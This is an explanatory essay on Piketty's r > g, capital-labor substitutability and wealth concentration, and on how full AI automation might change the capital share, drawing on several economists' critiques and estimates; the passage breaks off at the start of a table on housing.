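# Capital, Labor and Piketty's r > g Under AI Automation

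## What does it mean for capital and labor to be substitutes or complements?

In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the economist Thomas Piketty argued that wealth tends to concentrate over generations when the return on capital, r, is well above the economy's growth rate, g. He also argued that owners of capital can take a growing share of all income as they accumulate more capital. Most economists who replied rejected the second claim. They argued that machines need workers, so adding machines lowers what each machine earns and raises wages, which makes the process self-correcting. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reopened the dispute in December 2025 with *Capital in the 22nd Century*. They side with Piketty's critics about the past, but they expect this correction to fail once AI and robots can do nearly everything people do. Much of the disagreement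 depends on how easily capital can replace labor, which economists measure with a number called the elasticity of substitution.

### Capital, labor and their shares

Capital means everything productive besides labor, such as the chair and scissors in a barber shop, the equipment in a factory, buildings, software, and the chips in a data center. Piketty's measure also includes housing, land and financial wealth. The *labor share* is the fraction of income paid to people for their work, and the *capital share* is the fraction that goes to owners of capital.

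Splitting income this way takes some judgment. Karabarbounis (2023) points out in *Perspectives on the Labor Share* that an Uber driver supplies both time and a car, but the tax authorities see a single sum. His preferred method splits self-employment income and taxes on production between labor and capital in the same proportions as the rest of income. By this method, American workers received about 62 percent of income in 2019 and owners of capital about 38 percent.

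The split of income between capital and labor matters for inequality because a small group owns most of the capital. Concentrated ownership has little effect on inequality if the asset earns little income. Trammell and Patel note that two private firms grow 60 to 80 percent of America's carrots, and that this adds almost nothing to income inequality. The labor share is still only a rough guide to who is rich, because workers also collect dividends and executives draw salaries.

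Economists explain what workers and machines earn by their *marginal product*, the output that one more worker or machine adds when everything else stays fixed. A firm in a competitive market keeps hiring as long as another worker brings in more than the wage, so the wage settles near the marginal product of labor. The yearly rent on a machine likewise settles near the marginal product of capital.

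Part of that rent only offsets *depreciation*, the value machines lose in a year as they wear out and go out of date. If a machine adds $100 to output in a year and loses $10 of its value, its owner is $90 ahead. Below, R is the yearly rent per dollar of capital before depreciation, and r is the return after it. The growth rate g is the yearly growth of the economy, and the capital/income ratio β is the value of the capital stock divided by one year's national income.

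Each share can also be measured gross or net of depreciation. The *gross* capital share counts depreciation as part of capital's income, while the *net* share subtracts it from both capital's income and total income. American depreciation was about $3.5 trillion in 2019, which lowers a gross capital share of 38 percent to a net share of roughly 25 percent. The gross and net shares can also move differently over time. Bridgman (2014), in *Is Labor's Loss Capital's Gain?*, found that the US gross labor share was at its lowest level on record while the net labor share was still within its historical range.

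Whether to use the gross or net capital share depends on the question. In *Deciphering the Fall and Rise in the Net Capital Share*, Rognlie (2015) imagines an industry that produces most of its output with short-lived software. Its gross capital share is high, but its net share may be low because the owners must keep paying engineers to replace the software. Rognlie therefore prefers net shares for questions about who ends up with the income, as Piketty does. Karabarbounis prefers gross shares, partly because statistical agencies have to estimate depreciation, and their errors carry over into the net figures.

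### The elasticity of substitution

A carpenter with two hands has little use for a third hammer. In Trammell and Patel's example, hammers lose value when there are too few hands to swing them, and hands gain value when hammers are plentiful. But if a robot could swing its own hammer, a second robot would be about as useful as the first.

The *elasticity of substitution*, written σ (sigma), measures where an economy falls between these cases. It is the percentage by which firms change their ratio of capital to labor when the relative price of the two changes by 1 percent. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), by the economist Brian Albrecht in Economic Forces, gives an example in which wages rise 10 percent relative to the cost of equipment and firms respond by using 20 percent more equipment per worker, which is an elasticity of 2. Left and right shoes have an elasticity of about zero,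 since nobody buys extra left shoes just because they are cheaper.

The same definition shows why the debate over the capital share depends on whether σ is above or below 1. If capital per worker rises by 1 percent, firms will use the extra capital only if its price falls by 1/σ percent relative to wages. With σ = 2, the relative price falls by 0.5 percent while the quantity rises by 1 percent, so capital's income grows relative to labor's. With σ = 0.5, the relative price falls by 2 percent, so capital's income shrinks relative to labor's even though there is more capital. At σ = 1, the changes in price and quantity cancel out, and the shares stay the same.

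Economists call capital and labor *gross complements* when σ is below 1 and *gross substitutes* when it is above 1. Trammell and Patel compare the owners of capital under gross complements to the owners of oases in a desert. Each owner gains by digging another well. But if they all dig until the desert is a swamp, the price of water falls by a larger factor than the quantity rises, so their combined income falls.

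The standard formula for this is the constant-elasticity production function, which Piketty (2015), in *About Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, uses as well:

$$Y = \left[aK^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-a)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Y is output, K capital and L labor, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight capital has in production. If each input earns its marginal product, the ratio of capital's income to labor's income is

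$$\frac{RK}{wL} = \frac{a}{1-a}\left(\frac{K}{L}\right)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}$$

where w is the wage. The exponent is negative when σ is below 1, zero at 1 and positive above it.

At σ = 0, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like the shoes (the Leontief case). At infinite σ, they are *perfect substitutes*: the function is a simple sum, and a machine replaces a worker at a fixed rate. At σ = 1, the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas function, which Robert Solow used in the original version of his growth model. In a Cobb–Douglas economy, capital's and labor's shares of income are constant by construction, whatever happens to the capital stock or the general level of technology. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) recounts that economists who wanted to study how technology might favor capital at labor's expense had to drop that assumption, so they adopted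 the more flexible function, which allows other values of σ.

Piketty's claim is about capital's net share, its share of income after depreciation. When the rent on capital falls, the return after depreciation falls by a larger percentage, so the net elasticity is always below the gross one. Raval (2019) shows in *What's Wrong with Capital in the Twenty-First Century's Model?* that the net elasticity equals the gross elasticity times the ratio of the net to the gross capital share. In the United States, the gross share was on average about 30 percent larger than the net share between 1970 and 2010, so extra capital raises the net share only if the gross elasticity is above roughly 1.3.

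### Ten times the capital

In an economy with a gross capital share of 35 percent, close to the American figure, capital's income is 35/65, or 0.54, of labor's. If capital per worker rises tenfold and nothing else changes, the formula multiplies that ratio by ten raised to the power (σ − 1)/σ. For σ = 2 this factor is 3.16, so the new ratio is 1.70 and the capital share is 1.70/2.70, or 63 percent. The other columns follow from the same production function.

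| σ | Capital share | Output per worker | Wage | Rent per unit of capital (R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | × 1.46 | × 2.13 | × 0.02 |
| 1 | 35% | × 2.24 | × 2.24 | × 0.22 |
| 2 | 63% | × 3.09 | × 1.76 | × 0.56 |
| Infinite | 84% | × 4.15 | × 1.00 | × 1.00 |

In the first row, owners have ten times as many machines but collect about a fifth of their former income. Even an unlimited supply of machines would raise output by only 54 percent, because there would be too few workers to run them. In the last two rows, output has no such limit, and the economy could produce something with no workers at all.

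The example also covers better machines, because in Raval's version of the function, making every machine ten times as productive has the same effect on output and shares as having ten times as many machines. Under gross complements, then, better chips lower the capital share, all else equal.

Savers would not build this much capital in every row, so the assumption that nothing else changed is a strong one. Suppose the capital stock starts at three years' output and loses 5 percent of its value a year. R then starts at 11.7 percent and r at 6.7 percent. With σ = 1, the tenfold increase would push R down to 2.6 percent, well below the depreciation rate, and people would stop replacing worn-out machines long before that point. With σ = 2, R falls to 6.5 percent and r to 1.5 percent. The gross capital share rises from 35 to 63 percent, but the net share rises only from about 24 to 28 percent,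 because most of capital's gross gain would go into replacing machines.

### A smaller share can still mean higher pay

The wage column is the easiest to misjudge, because the wage can rise while the labor share falls. With σ = 2, the labor share drops from 65 to 37 percent, but the wage rises by about three quarters. The wage equals the labor share times output per worker, and although the labor share is 43 percent smaller, output per worker is three times as large. The wage stays flat only with perfect substitutes, because then a worker adds the same amount to output however many machines there are.

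Under perfect substitution, the standard production function gives labor a constant marginal product above zero, however much capital exists. Albrecht writes instead that it falls to zero regardless of the amount of capital. If a robot can do a job 1 percent more cheaply than a person, a person who accepts 1 percent less can still get the job. The wage falls to zero only if the cost of the robot's work does too.

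Trammell's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (Forethought, 2026) illustrates the point with Italy. Non-Italians collectively earn far more than Italians, so Italians' share of world income is small. Yet an Italian's pay is higher than it would be in a world without foreigners, because Italians can trade with them.

In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) apply this arithmetic to historical data to find the labor share that would maximize wages at a given amount of capital per worker. A larger share gives workers more of each dollar of output, but a technology that leaves more of the work to people may produce less output. Autor and Kausik estimate that the United States and eleven other industrialized countries all have labor shares above the wage-maximizing level. They also estimate that the falling labor share contributed about 16 percent of American real wage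 growth between 1954 and 2019.

I would trust the arithmetic more than the estimate.

The 16 percent comes from comparing technologies with different labor shares at the same measured productivity, and the result depends on the unit used to measure capital per hour of work. Autor and Kausik also assume competitive markets. Where the labor share falls because firms have gained market power, they expect wages to fall too.

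With more than two inputs, AI can lower wages even in competitive markets. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) models AI as competing with workers at tasks, while ordinary physical capital supports both. More AI lowers labor's share of income when the elasticity of substitution between AI and labor exceeds 1, but it lowers wages only when that elasticity exceeds about 3. Between those values, more AI raises wages while reducing labor's share. Above 3, wages fall because the same buildings and equipment have to serve much more work, so each worker gets less out of them.

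Wages can also grow more slowly than they otherwise would. In *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, Krugman (2026) expects the current AI boom to have this effect. He thinks mass unemployment is unlikely, an outright fall in real wages is conceivable, and labor's share will decline faster than before.

### Gross substitutes, perfect substitutes and automation

Participants in the debate often conflate three claims: that capital and labor are gross substitutes, that capital can accumulate indefinitely, and that the capital share will approach 100 percent. Capital and labor are gross substitutes if σ is above 1, in which case accumulating capital raises the capital share. Albrecht stresses that the share might climb from 30 to 70 percent and stop there, because accumulation ends once the return no longer covers depreciation and the reward that savers require for waiting. With the numbers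 above and σ = 2, R never falls below 4.1 percent, or 35 percent of its starting value, however much capital there is. Because depreciation is 5 percent, capital would stop growing and labor would keep a share of income. If the floor on R were high enough, machines could go on building machines indefinitely, and the capital share would approach 100 percent.

Trammell and Patel's forecast requires an elasticity of substitution above 1 and capital that keeps accumulating. It does not require perfect substitution, which is a much stronger claim. They define *full automation* as a state in which capital is abundant and every good and service, or a close substitute for it, can be made without human work. People might still work in such an economy, and their wages might be very high.

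Automation is a change in technology that lets machines do tasks only people could do before. Buying every carpenter a second hammer is capital accumulation, while inventing a robot that swings the hammer is automation. In the production function, automation can appear as a larger a with σ unchanged. If a rises from 0.35 to 0.45 in a Cobb–Douglas economy, where σ is 1, the labor share falls from 65 to 55 percent even if the capital stock stays the same. A falling labor share therefore doesn't prove that capital and labor are gross substitutes, and automation can lower the labor share even when σ is below 1. Automation can also raise σ, so elasticities that economists estimate from past data may be a poor guide to an economy with more automation. Trammell and Patel's case rests on that possibility.

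## How does Piketty get from r > g to rising inequality?

People often use the slogan r > g for both of Piketty's arguments, about capital's share of income and about the concentration of wealth. Either could hold without the other. Capital's share of income could grow in a country where every family owned the same amount of capital, and a few families could come to own nearly all the capital in a country where that share never changed.

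### Slower growth and the capital share

*Capital in the Twenty-First Century* bases its argument about capital's share on two equations that Piketty calls the fundamental laws of capitalism. The first is an accounting identity in which the capital share equals the return on capital times the capital/income ratio, or r × β. If a country's capital is worth six years of national income and earns 5 percent a year, its owners collect 30 percent of income. Piketty measures income and saving after depreciation, so this is the net share.

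The second law, β = s/g, gives the level that β approaches in the long run, where s is the fraction of national income that the country saves. Take a country with an income of 100 and capital of 600 that saves 12 a year. The saving adds 2 percent to its capital, so if income also grows by 2 percent, β stays at 6. Suppose growth then slows to 1 percent while the country still saves 12 percent of its income. Capital now grows faster than income, and β rises toward 12, the level at which the same saving rate adds only 1 percent a year to capital. At 1 percent growth, β would take about 70 years to rise from 6 to 9.

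Piketty expects growth to slow, mainly because populations will stop growing. In the book's central scenario, world growth falls to about 1.5 percent while the saving rate stays near 10 percent. That would bring β to between 6 and 7 by 2100, roughly the level in Europe before the First World War.

What a higher β does to r and to the capital share depends on σ. With the production function from the previous section, Piketty derives

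$$r = a\,\beta^{-1/\sigma}, \qquad r\beta = a\,\beta^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}$$

where σ is the net elasticity, because output here is net of depreciation. The table applies these formulas to the country above, with a set so that r is 5 percent when β is 6.

| Case | β | Capital share | r | r − g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 2% | 6 | 30% | 5.00% | 3.00 points |
| Growth of 1%, σ = 0.5 | 12 | 15% | 1.25% | 0.25 points |
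| Growth of 1%, σ = 1 | 12 | 30% | 2.50% | 1.50 points |
| Growth of 1%, σ = 1.5 | 12 | 38% | 3.15% | 2.15 points |

Slower growth doubles β in all three cases, but the capital share rises only in the last. Piketty puts σ between 1.3 and 1.6, which would give a capital share of 35 to 39 percent in this example. Most other economists' estimates of σ are lower.

The last column shows that the gap between r and g shrinks in every case, because r falls by more than the one point that growth does. The gap would stay at 3 points only if σ were about 3.1. So if people save as Piketty assumes, the slowdown that raises capital's share of income also weakens the force that he thinks concentrates wealth.

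Piketty also expects r to hold up because it has done so before. In his historical data, capital earned 4 to 5 percent a year even as the capital stock changed greatly. Bruegel's *The Piketty theory controversy* quotes the economist Brad DeLong, who reads Piketty as agnostic about the cause. Capital might replace labor easily, the rich might use their influence to protect their returns, or societies might simply regard that rate as fair. Piketty has since played down the technological explanation. He wrote in 2015 that robots and easy substitution may matter in the future, but he attributed the recent rise in both β and the capital share mostly to real estate and energy, changes in relative prices, and shifts in bargaining power.

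### Would people keep saving as growth slows?

The weakest step in this argument is the constant saving rate. Krusell and Smith (2014), in *Is Piketty's "Second Law of Capitalism" Fundamental?*, point out that Piketty holds the saving rate constant after subtracting depreciation, and that a country with more capital has to spend more on replacing what wears out.

If capital in the country above loses 5 percent of its value each year, a capital stock of 600 costs 30 a year to maintain. Output before depreciation is then 130, and the country invests 42 of it, or 32 percent. Once β reaches 12, maintenance costs 60 and output before depreciation is 160, so the country has to invest 72, or 45 percent. At a growth rate of 0.1 percent, it would have to invest 87 percent of its output. As growth approaches zero, this share approaches 100 percent and the share left for consumption approaches zero.

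The textbook growth model instead holds the gross saving rate constant. If the country keeps investing 32 percent of its output when growth falls from 2 to 1 percent, β rises from 6 to only about 7.4. With σ = 1.5, the capital share then reaches 32 percent instead of 38. In Krusell and Smith's own example, which starts from 3 percent growth, halving growth raises β from 3.9 to 5, an increase of less than 30 percent, whereas Piketty's formula implies a doubling.

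Their correction incidentally helps Piketty's other argument, because r falls less when less capital accumulates. With β = 7.4 and σ = 1.5, r is about 4.4 percent, so the gap between r and g widens slightly, from 3 percentage points to 3.4. With σ = 0.5, the gap still narrows, to 2.3 points.

DeLong objected to an early version of the paper in Equitable Growth's *Department of "Huh?!"*, because Krusell and Smith had assumed that capital depreciates by 10 percent a year, which he thought far too high. The economist James Hamilton answered in Econbrowser's *Educating Brad DeLong* (2014) that any positive rate leads to the same absurd end point, in which a country without growth invests its whole output. Hamilton is right about the end point, but the rate affects how far β rises before then. In the example, with gross saving constant, halving growth raises β to 6.9 if depreciation is 10 percent,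 7.4 if it is 5 percent and 8.3 if it is 2 percent, all well below 12.

Krusell and Smith also compare the assumptions with American data since 1950. Gross and net saving were both higher in decades of faster growth, and net saving fell as growth slowed, until it was close to zero by the early 2010s. This fits a standard theory in which people save to smooth their consumption over time: if incomes have stopped growing, a household can spend all its wages and interest without drawing down its wealth, so its net saving is zero. But six decades from one country are thin evidence. Krusell and Smith acknowledge that net saving and growth show no clear relationship across the rich countries that Piketty and his coauthor Gabriel Zucman studied for 1970 to 2010, which they attribute to other differences between the countries.

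As Raval notes, slower growth still raises β under this objection, but by less. The increase is modest and has little effect on the capital share at any σ that economists consider plausible.

### How a gap between r and g spreads fortunes apart

The argument about concentration starts from a fortune that grows at the rate r, minus whatever its owner spends, while average income grows at g. It does not depend on either of the two laws.

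Even then, r > g doesn't create inequality by itself. In Piketty's example, r is 5 percent and g is 1 percent, so a family that reinvests a fifth of its capital income and spends the rest will see its wealth grow exactly as fast as the economy. If all families start equal and do this, they stay equal. Most standard growth models have r above g in the long run, including models in which everyone owns the same amount. If r were below g, owners would have to reinvest more than their entire return to keep capital growing as fast as income, which economists take as a sign that a country has built too much capital.

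Family fortunes diverge because families differ in luck and habits. Some have one child and others have five, some invest well, some go bankrupt, and some spend everything they inherit. The larger the gap between r and g, the more these differences increase inequality. If r is 5 percent and g is 1 percent, a family that reinvests its whole return for 30 years becomes 3.2 times as rich relative to average income. If r were 3 percent, it would become only 1.8 times as rich. A wide gap also makes it harder for people who live on wages to catch up by saving.

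Charles Jones works out a simple version in *Pareto and Piketty* (2014). People spend a constant fraction c of their wealth each year and pay a wealth tax at rate τ, so their wealth relative to the average grows at r − g − τ − c for as long as they live. Each person faces the same constant risk of death, and every newborn inherits the same amount. The richest people are therefore the ones who have lived longest. This produces a *Pareto distribution*, in which the fraction of people above any level of wealth is that level raised to a fixed negative power. Jones measures its inequality with

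$$\eta = \frac{r - g - \tau - c}{n + d}$$

where n is the population growth rate and d the death rate. The richest 1 percent own a fraction 100^(η − 1) of all wealth.

Suppose people spend 2 percent of their wealth a year, pay no wealth tax, and n + d is also 2 percent. If r exceeds g by 3 points, η is 0.5 and the richest 1 percent own 10 percent of wealth. At 3.4 points they own 25 percent, and at 3.6 points they own 40 percent. As Equitable Growth's *The Pareto distribution and r > g* explains, if the top 1 percent own 40 percent of all wealth, the top 0.01 percent own 40 percent of that, or 16 percent of the total.

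In each of these cases inequality rises to a new level and stays there. Individual fortunes keep growing faster than the economy, but death and the division of estates continually remove people from the top, and newcomers replace them. In this example, the distribution stops settling down only when the gap reaches 4 points, so that wealth grows as fast as the population turns over.

Piketty's own model has the same structure but uses random differences in families' taste for saving in place of random lifespans. He reports that raising r − g from 2 to 3 percentage points is enough to move an economy from moderate wealth inequality, with the top 1 percent owning 20 to 30 percent, to the level of Europe before the First World War, at 50 to 60 percent. The model itself yields only a coefficient that describes how wealth is distributed among the rich. This coefficient is the average wealth of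 people above a high cutoff divided by the cutoff, and it rises from 2.28 to 3.25. If the whole population followed Jones's formula, those values would correspond to top 1 percent shares of about 13 and 24 percent. Actual shares are higher because the poorer half of the population owns almost nothing. The increase is large either way, but the exact shares depend on the wealth of people below the cutoff, which the model doesn't describe.

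### Do the rich earn more on their wealth?

Piketty also argues that r rises with the size of a fortune, which would widen the gap at the top even if the average return didn't change. Wealthy people rarely publish their returns, so he uses the endowments of about 850 American universities as a stand-in. Between 1980 and 2010, endowments of less than $100 million earned about 6.2 percent a year after inflation and management costs. Those above $1 billion earned 8.8 percent, and those of Harvard, Yale and Princeton earned 10.2 percent. He attributes the difference mainly to scale. A very large endowment can pay for a team of managers and for unusual investments at a cost that is a tiny fraction of its assets.

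Forbes-type rankings of the rich also suggest that the largest fortunes grew by 6 to 7 percent a year in real terms, while average wealth grew by 1 to 2 percent.

Neither source establishes how family fortunes change over time. A university has no heirs, pays little tax and never retires, so its endowment is poor evidence about family wealth, though it is good evidence about investment returns. Large endowments also invested heavily in risky assets, which did unusually well from 1980 to 2010. Growth in the top places on the rich lists overstates what any particular rich person could expect to earn, because the people there today got there partly through successful investments, and many people on earlier lists have dropped off.

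### Wealth before and after 1914

Piketty's historical data are the least disputed part of his work. In his estimates, the richest tenth of Europeans owned about 90 percent of private wealth in 1910, and the richest tenth of Americans owned about 80 percent. The top 1 percent in France and Britain held 60 percent or more. Parisian estate records, which Piketty and his coauthors followed from the early nineteenth century, show large inherited fortunes lasting across generations. In this period, capital earned about 5 percent a year before tax, taxes were very low, and the economy grew 1 to 1.5 percent a year.

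Two world wars and the Depression broke this pattern. Bombing, nationalization and inflation destroyed fortunes, and governments introduced steeply progressive taxes. Private wealth in Europe fell from six or seven years of national income to two or three by the 1950s. Growth was also exceptionally fast during postwar reconstruction. Piketty estimates that for most of the twentieth century the worldwide return on capital, after taxes and capital losses, was below the growth rate, so r > g did not hold. By the 1960s the top 1 percent's share of wealth had fallen sharply in Britain, France and the United States.

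European wealth had recovered to five or six years of income by the 2000s, but its ownership was much less concentrated than in 1910. The top tenth held a little over 60 percent, and the top 1 percent in France and Britain held 25 to 30 percent. The United States is now more unequal than Europe. Jones cites estimates by Emmanuel Saez and Zucman that the top 1 percent of Americans held about 40 percent of wealth in 2010, close to the earlier peak.

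Much of the old wealth was farmland. French land was worth nearly five years of national income in 1700 and about 12 percent of one year's income in 2010. Jones notes that this doesn't change the result for wealth concentration, because in his model the gap between r and g has the same effect whether people accumulate land or factories. But it greatly affects estimates of σ, since people can't produce more land when its price rises.

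The history fits the theory, but it isn't a strong test of it. War, inflation and high taxes lowered r and also reduced large fortunes directly, while faster growth raised g in the same decades. With only one great fall in inequality and one partial recovery, it is hard to tell how much of the change came through r − g and how much would have happened anyway. The recent American increase is especially weak evidence, since Jones attributes it to falling saving rates among everyone except the rich, higher pay at the top and rising real estate prices.

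### Spending, heirs and taxes

In *Yes, r > g. So What?* (2015), Gregory Mankiw challenges the book's strongest claims, that r > g is "the central contradiction of capitalism" and leads to an "endless inegalitarian spiral." He argues that the heirs of a rich family will keep pulling away from everyone else only if r exceeds g by enough to offset three things. Heirs typically spend about 3 percent of their wealth a year, by Mankiw's estimate. They also divide it among their children, which lowers wealth per descendant by about 2 percent a year if the number of descendants doubles every 35 years. Taxes on estates and capital income take roughly another 2 percent. So r would have to exceed g by about 7 percentage points, but Piketty puts r itself at only 4 or 5 percent.

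The calculation is a good argument against an endless spiral, but two of its numbers are too high for the very rich. At a 3 percent spending rate, someone with $10 billion would spend $300 million a year. Piketty argues that owners of the largest fortunes use only a tiny fraction of them for personal consumption and spend mostly on influence, prestige and power. The 2 percent for division among heirs also leaves out marriage. If each couple has two children who marry into equally rich families, every new couple inherits as much as their parents had, so the fortunes are not diluted.

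Mankiw's third number, for taxes, holds only if governments keep those taxes in place. This is close to Piketty's own position, since he attributes much of the concentration of wealth before 1914 to low taxes.

Mankiw's deductions also don't remove the effect of r − g on inequality. In Jones's formula, spending, taxes and the number of heirs lower the level at which inequality settles, but a wider gap between r and g still raises it. Mankiw's arithmetic does show that an average heir earning an average return will not pull steadily away from the rest of society. To stay at the top for generations, a family would have to be unusually frugal or lucky, or earn returns like those of Harvard's endowment.

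### When r falls along with g

Jones agrees with Piketty that economic theory supports a link between r − g and top wealth inequality. But he objects that r, g and people's spending all influence one another, so changing one while holding the others fixed is risky.

He shows this with his own model. Total wealth per person has to grow at the same rate as the economy, which restricts how fast individuals' wealth can grow. Under some common assumptions about saving and about how the government uses tax revenue, the numerator in his formula reduces to population growth, so that

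$$\eta = \frac{n}{n + d}$$

Now neither r − g nor the wealth tax affects inequality. Faster population growth increases it, contrary to what Piketty expects, because newborns then share the estates of a smaller number of dead people and so start out poorer than average. With no population growth, everyone would own the same amount even though r is above g.

This proves that the link can vanish, but it is not a realistic account of wealth. For the richest 1 percent to own 35 to 40 percent of it, as in the United States, η would have to be nearly 0.8, which means the population growth rate would have to be three or four times the death rate. Random returns and differences in saving must account for much of the concentration in any real country, and r − g amplifies both in Piketty's model.

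Growth also affects r through people's willingness to save. In the standard model of families that plan far ahead, r = θ + γg, where θ measures impatience and γ measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption to consumption that rises over time. Piketty's example sets θ to 3 percent, γ to 2 and g to 1 percent, so r is 5 percent. If growth stops, r falls to 3 percent and the gap between r and g narrows from 4 points to 3. With γ = 1, the gap stays at 3 points whatever the growth rate. Slower growth widens the gap only when γ is below 1, and Krusell and Smith report that most researchers use a value of 1 or somewhat more.

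Krusell and Smith check this in a simulated economy where people differ in patience and face spells of unemployment. They lower growth from about 2.8 percent a year to zero, with γ equal to 1. The gap between r and g hardly changes, and the richest 1 percent hold 21 percent of wealth throughout. Overall inequality falls slightly, because poorer households save more to protect themselves against unemployment. But 21 percent is far below the American figure, so the model may be missing whatever concentrates wealth at the top.

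Piketty accepts part of this. In *Capital, Predistribution and Redistribution* (2016), he calls the effect of slower growth on r − g "fundamentally ambiguous". He still suspects that the gap is larger in low-growth societies, because measured returns in fast-growing economies include a reward for the work of moving capital into new businesses, while a rentier in a stagnant economy can earn the return with little effort. He adds that the question needs more research. The gap could also widen if countries compete for investment by cutting taxes on capital, which raises the after-tax return whatever happens to g.

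### Institutions and the limits of the slogan

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson reject the search for general laws of capitalism like Piketty's. In *The Rise and Decline of General Laws of Capitalism* (2014), they regress the top 1 percent's share of income in a range of countries on the gap between r and g, and find no sign that a larger gap goes with a larger share. They present this as a correlation, not a causal estimate. They accept that a higher r probably pushes toward inequality, but think other forces matter more.

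The test is a weak check on the claim about wealth because its outcome is the top share of *income*, and top incomes in recent decades have come largely from salaries and business earnings. Piketty himself attributes most of the rise in American top incomes between 1980 and 2010 to unequal pay, which he says has little to do with r − g. In models like his, a change in r − g also takes generations to work through to the distribution of wealth, so a comparison over a few years or decades could miss a large long-run effect. Still, the regressions are evidence against using r > g to explain why top incomes have risen since 1980.

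Acemoglu and Robinson argue more broadly that political institutions shape both technology and the distribution of income. They compare Sweden with South Africa, where the income share of the top 1 percent followed a similar path for much of the twentieth century. The share fell in Sweden as the country built a welfare state, and in South Africa during decades when the state was using racial laws to keep Black workers out of skilled jobs and hold down their pay. The top 1 percent's share alone therefore cannot show whether a country was becoming more equal or entrenching white rule.

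Piketty mostly agrees with his critics about institutions. In *Putting Distribution Back at the Center of Economics* (2015), he wrote that he does not view r > g as "the only or even the primary tool" for explaining the twentieth century or forecasting inequality in the twenty-first. He argues that political shocks and institutional change played a major role in the past and expects them to do so in the future. He defends a narrower claim than the book's language about a central contradiction suggests. With other causes of inequality between families held fixed, he argues, a larger gap between r and g makes wealth more concentrated and the ranking of families more persistent. He thinks slower population growth and tax competition could widen the gap again this century, but calls the outcome uncertain because it depends on the policies countries adopt.

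## Have capital and labor been substitutes or complements up to now?

Piketty's forecast that slower growth will raise capital's share of income requires a net σ above 1. In France, Germany, Britain and the United States, the capital/income ratio β and the capital share both fell in the first half of the twentieth century, and both rose between 1980 and 2010. If capital and labor were complements, the capital share should have fallen as β rose. From this pattern, Piketty estimated that σ was between 1.3 and 1.6. Most economists who have measured σ in other ways put it below 1.

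### Estimating σ from a century of data

In the standard model, when β rises by 1 percent, the capital share changes by 1 − 1/σ percent. If β rises from 4 to 6 over 40 years while the capital share rises from 26 to 30 percent, the share has risen about a third as much as β in proportional terms, which implies a σ of about 1.5. Raval fitted this relationship to Piketty's figures for the four countries and got 1.34, which is roughly consistent with this calculation.

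The weak point is an assumption about technology. In the model, the capital share depends on the quantity of capital multiplied by its productivity, and nobody observes that productivity directly. The economists Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez proved in 1978 that any σ can fit the same history, given some path of technology. In the example above, a σ of 0.5 fits equally well if capital became about 1.4 percent less productive each year. Raval cites an estimate by Pol Antràs that capital's productivity in the postwar United States fell by 1.3 to 1.6 percent a year, while other economists found that it rose by 0.4 percent. The estimates differ mainly because Antràs used a price index in which equipment prices fall faster, so he counts more capital and finds less output per unit of it.

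Raval ran a similar test on US manufacturing from 1970 to 2010. If he assumes that technology favored neither capital nor labor, he gets a gross σ of 1.9, which is within Piketty's range when converted to gross terms (1.7 to 2.1). If he allows technology to drift at a steady rate, σ falls to 0.56, with a confidence interval from 0.05 to 1.07. Dropping Piketty's assumption therefore removes most of the evidence for a high σ, though these data can't establish that σ is below 1.

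### Cheaper machines

One way around the problem is to look for places where capital became cheaper and see how firms responded. *The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (Karabarbounis and Neiman, 2013) uses data on 59 countries from 1975 to 2012. Over that period, labor's share of corporate income fell by about 5 percentage points worldwide, and the price of investment goods fell by 25 percent relative to consumer goods. Firms use more equipment when it gets cheaper, which raises capital's share if σ is above 1.

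Their main equation compares the trends across countries:

$$\frac{s_L}{1-s_L}\,\hat{s}_L = \gamma + (\sigma-1)\,\hat{\xi} + u$$

Here s_L is the labor share, ŝ_L its percentage change, ξ̂ the percentage change in the relative price of investment goods, and u an error term. The constant γ absorbs changes common to all countries, so a worldwide fall in both the labor share and the price of investment goods cannot by itself produce a high estimate of σ. The labor share also has to fall further in countries where investment goods got cheaper faster, which it did. Karabarbounis and Neiman's preferred estimate is 1.25. With a labor share of about 60 percent, this implies that the 25 percent fall in prices lowered the labor share by 0.4 × 0.25 × 25, or 2.5 percentage points, which is half of the actual decline.

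They also checked whether rising profit margins or faster improvement in machines could have inflated the estimate, and found little effect. The choice of labor share matters more. When they use the labor share of the whole economy instead of the corporate sector, the relationship is no longer statistically significant, and the data can't rule out a σ of 1. They prefer corporate data because figures for the whole economy depend on how statisticians split the income of the self-employed between labor and capital.

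Raval also objects that most countries import nearly all their capital goods, so the prices of these goods may have fallen fastest where governments opened up to trade, and trade can lower the labor share in other ways. While Karabarbounis and Neiman treat each country as moving from one stable state to another, Glover and Short (2019) model the transition itself. They estimate σ to be near or below 1 and conclude that capital accumulation can't explain the global decline in the labor share.

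### Rising prices and housing

Piketty, like Karabarbounis and Neiman, attributes capital's larger share to firms and households having more capital. Rognlie (2014), in *A note on Piketty and diminishing returns to capital*, asked whether the amount of capital had in fact grown. Piketty measures capital at its market value, which rises when people build more and also when existing assets become more expensive, but production depends on the assets themselves. Raval gives the example of a factory that the government becomes more likely to nationalize, which lowers its market value but leaves its machines unchanged.

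In the eight rich countries that Rognlie studied, national wealth rose on average by 2.23 years of national income between 1970 and 2010. Without capital gains it would have risen by only 0.35 years, so capital gains account for 84 percent of the increase. Piketty and Zucman pointed out that national accounts left research and development out of saving, which makes some past investment look like a capital gain. Rognlie therefore repeated the calculation with the book value of corporations, which leaves research out of both saving and wealth. On this measure, wealth rose by 1.98 years of income with capital gains and fell by 0.69 years without them. Raval also found that without capital gains, β no longer falls and then rises over the century in any of Piketty's four countries.

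Changing prices undermine Piketty's inference because they move β and the capital share together at any σ. If buildings become 10 percent more expensive and investors still require the same return, rents must rise by 10 percent too. Land is the clearest case because its price reflects expected rents, so higher rents raise both its value and its share of income.

Housing accounts for about 80 percent of the rise in β in Rognlie's eight countries. Over the same period, housing's share of net income rose by 3.4 percentage points, and the share of all other capital fell by 1.9 points. His later paper extends the comparison back to the years after the Second World War. The table shows his figures for the three countries with data from the 1950s, as percentages of net private income.

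| Country | Type of capital | 1950s | 1970s | 2000s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
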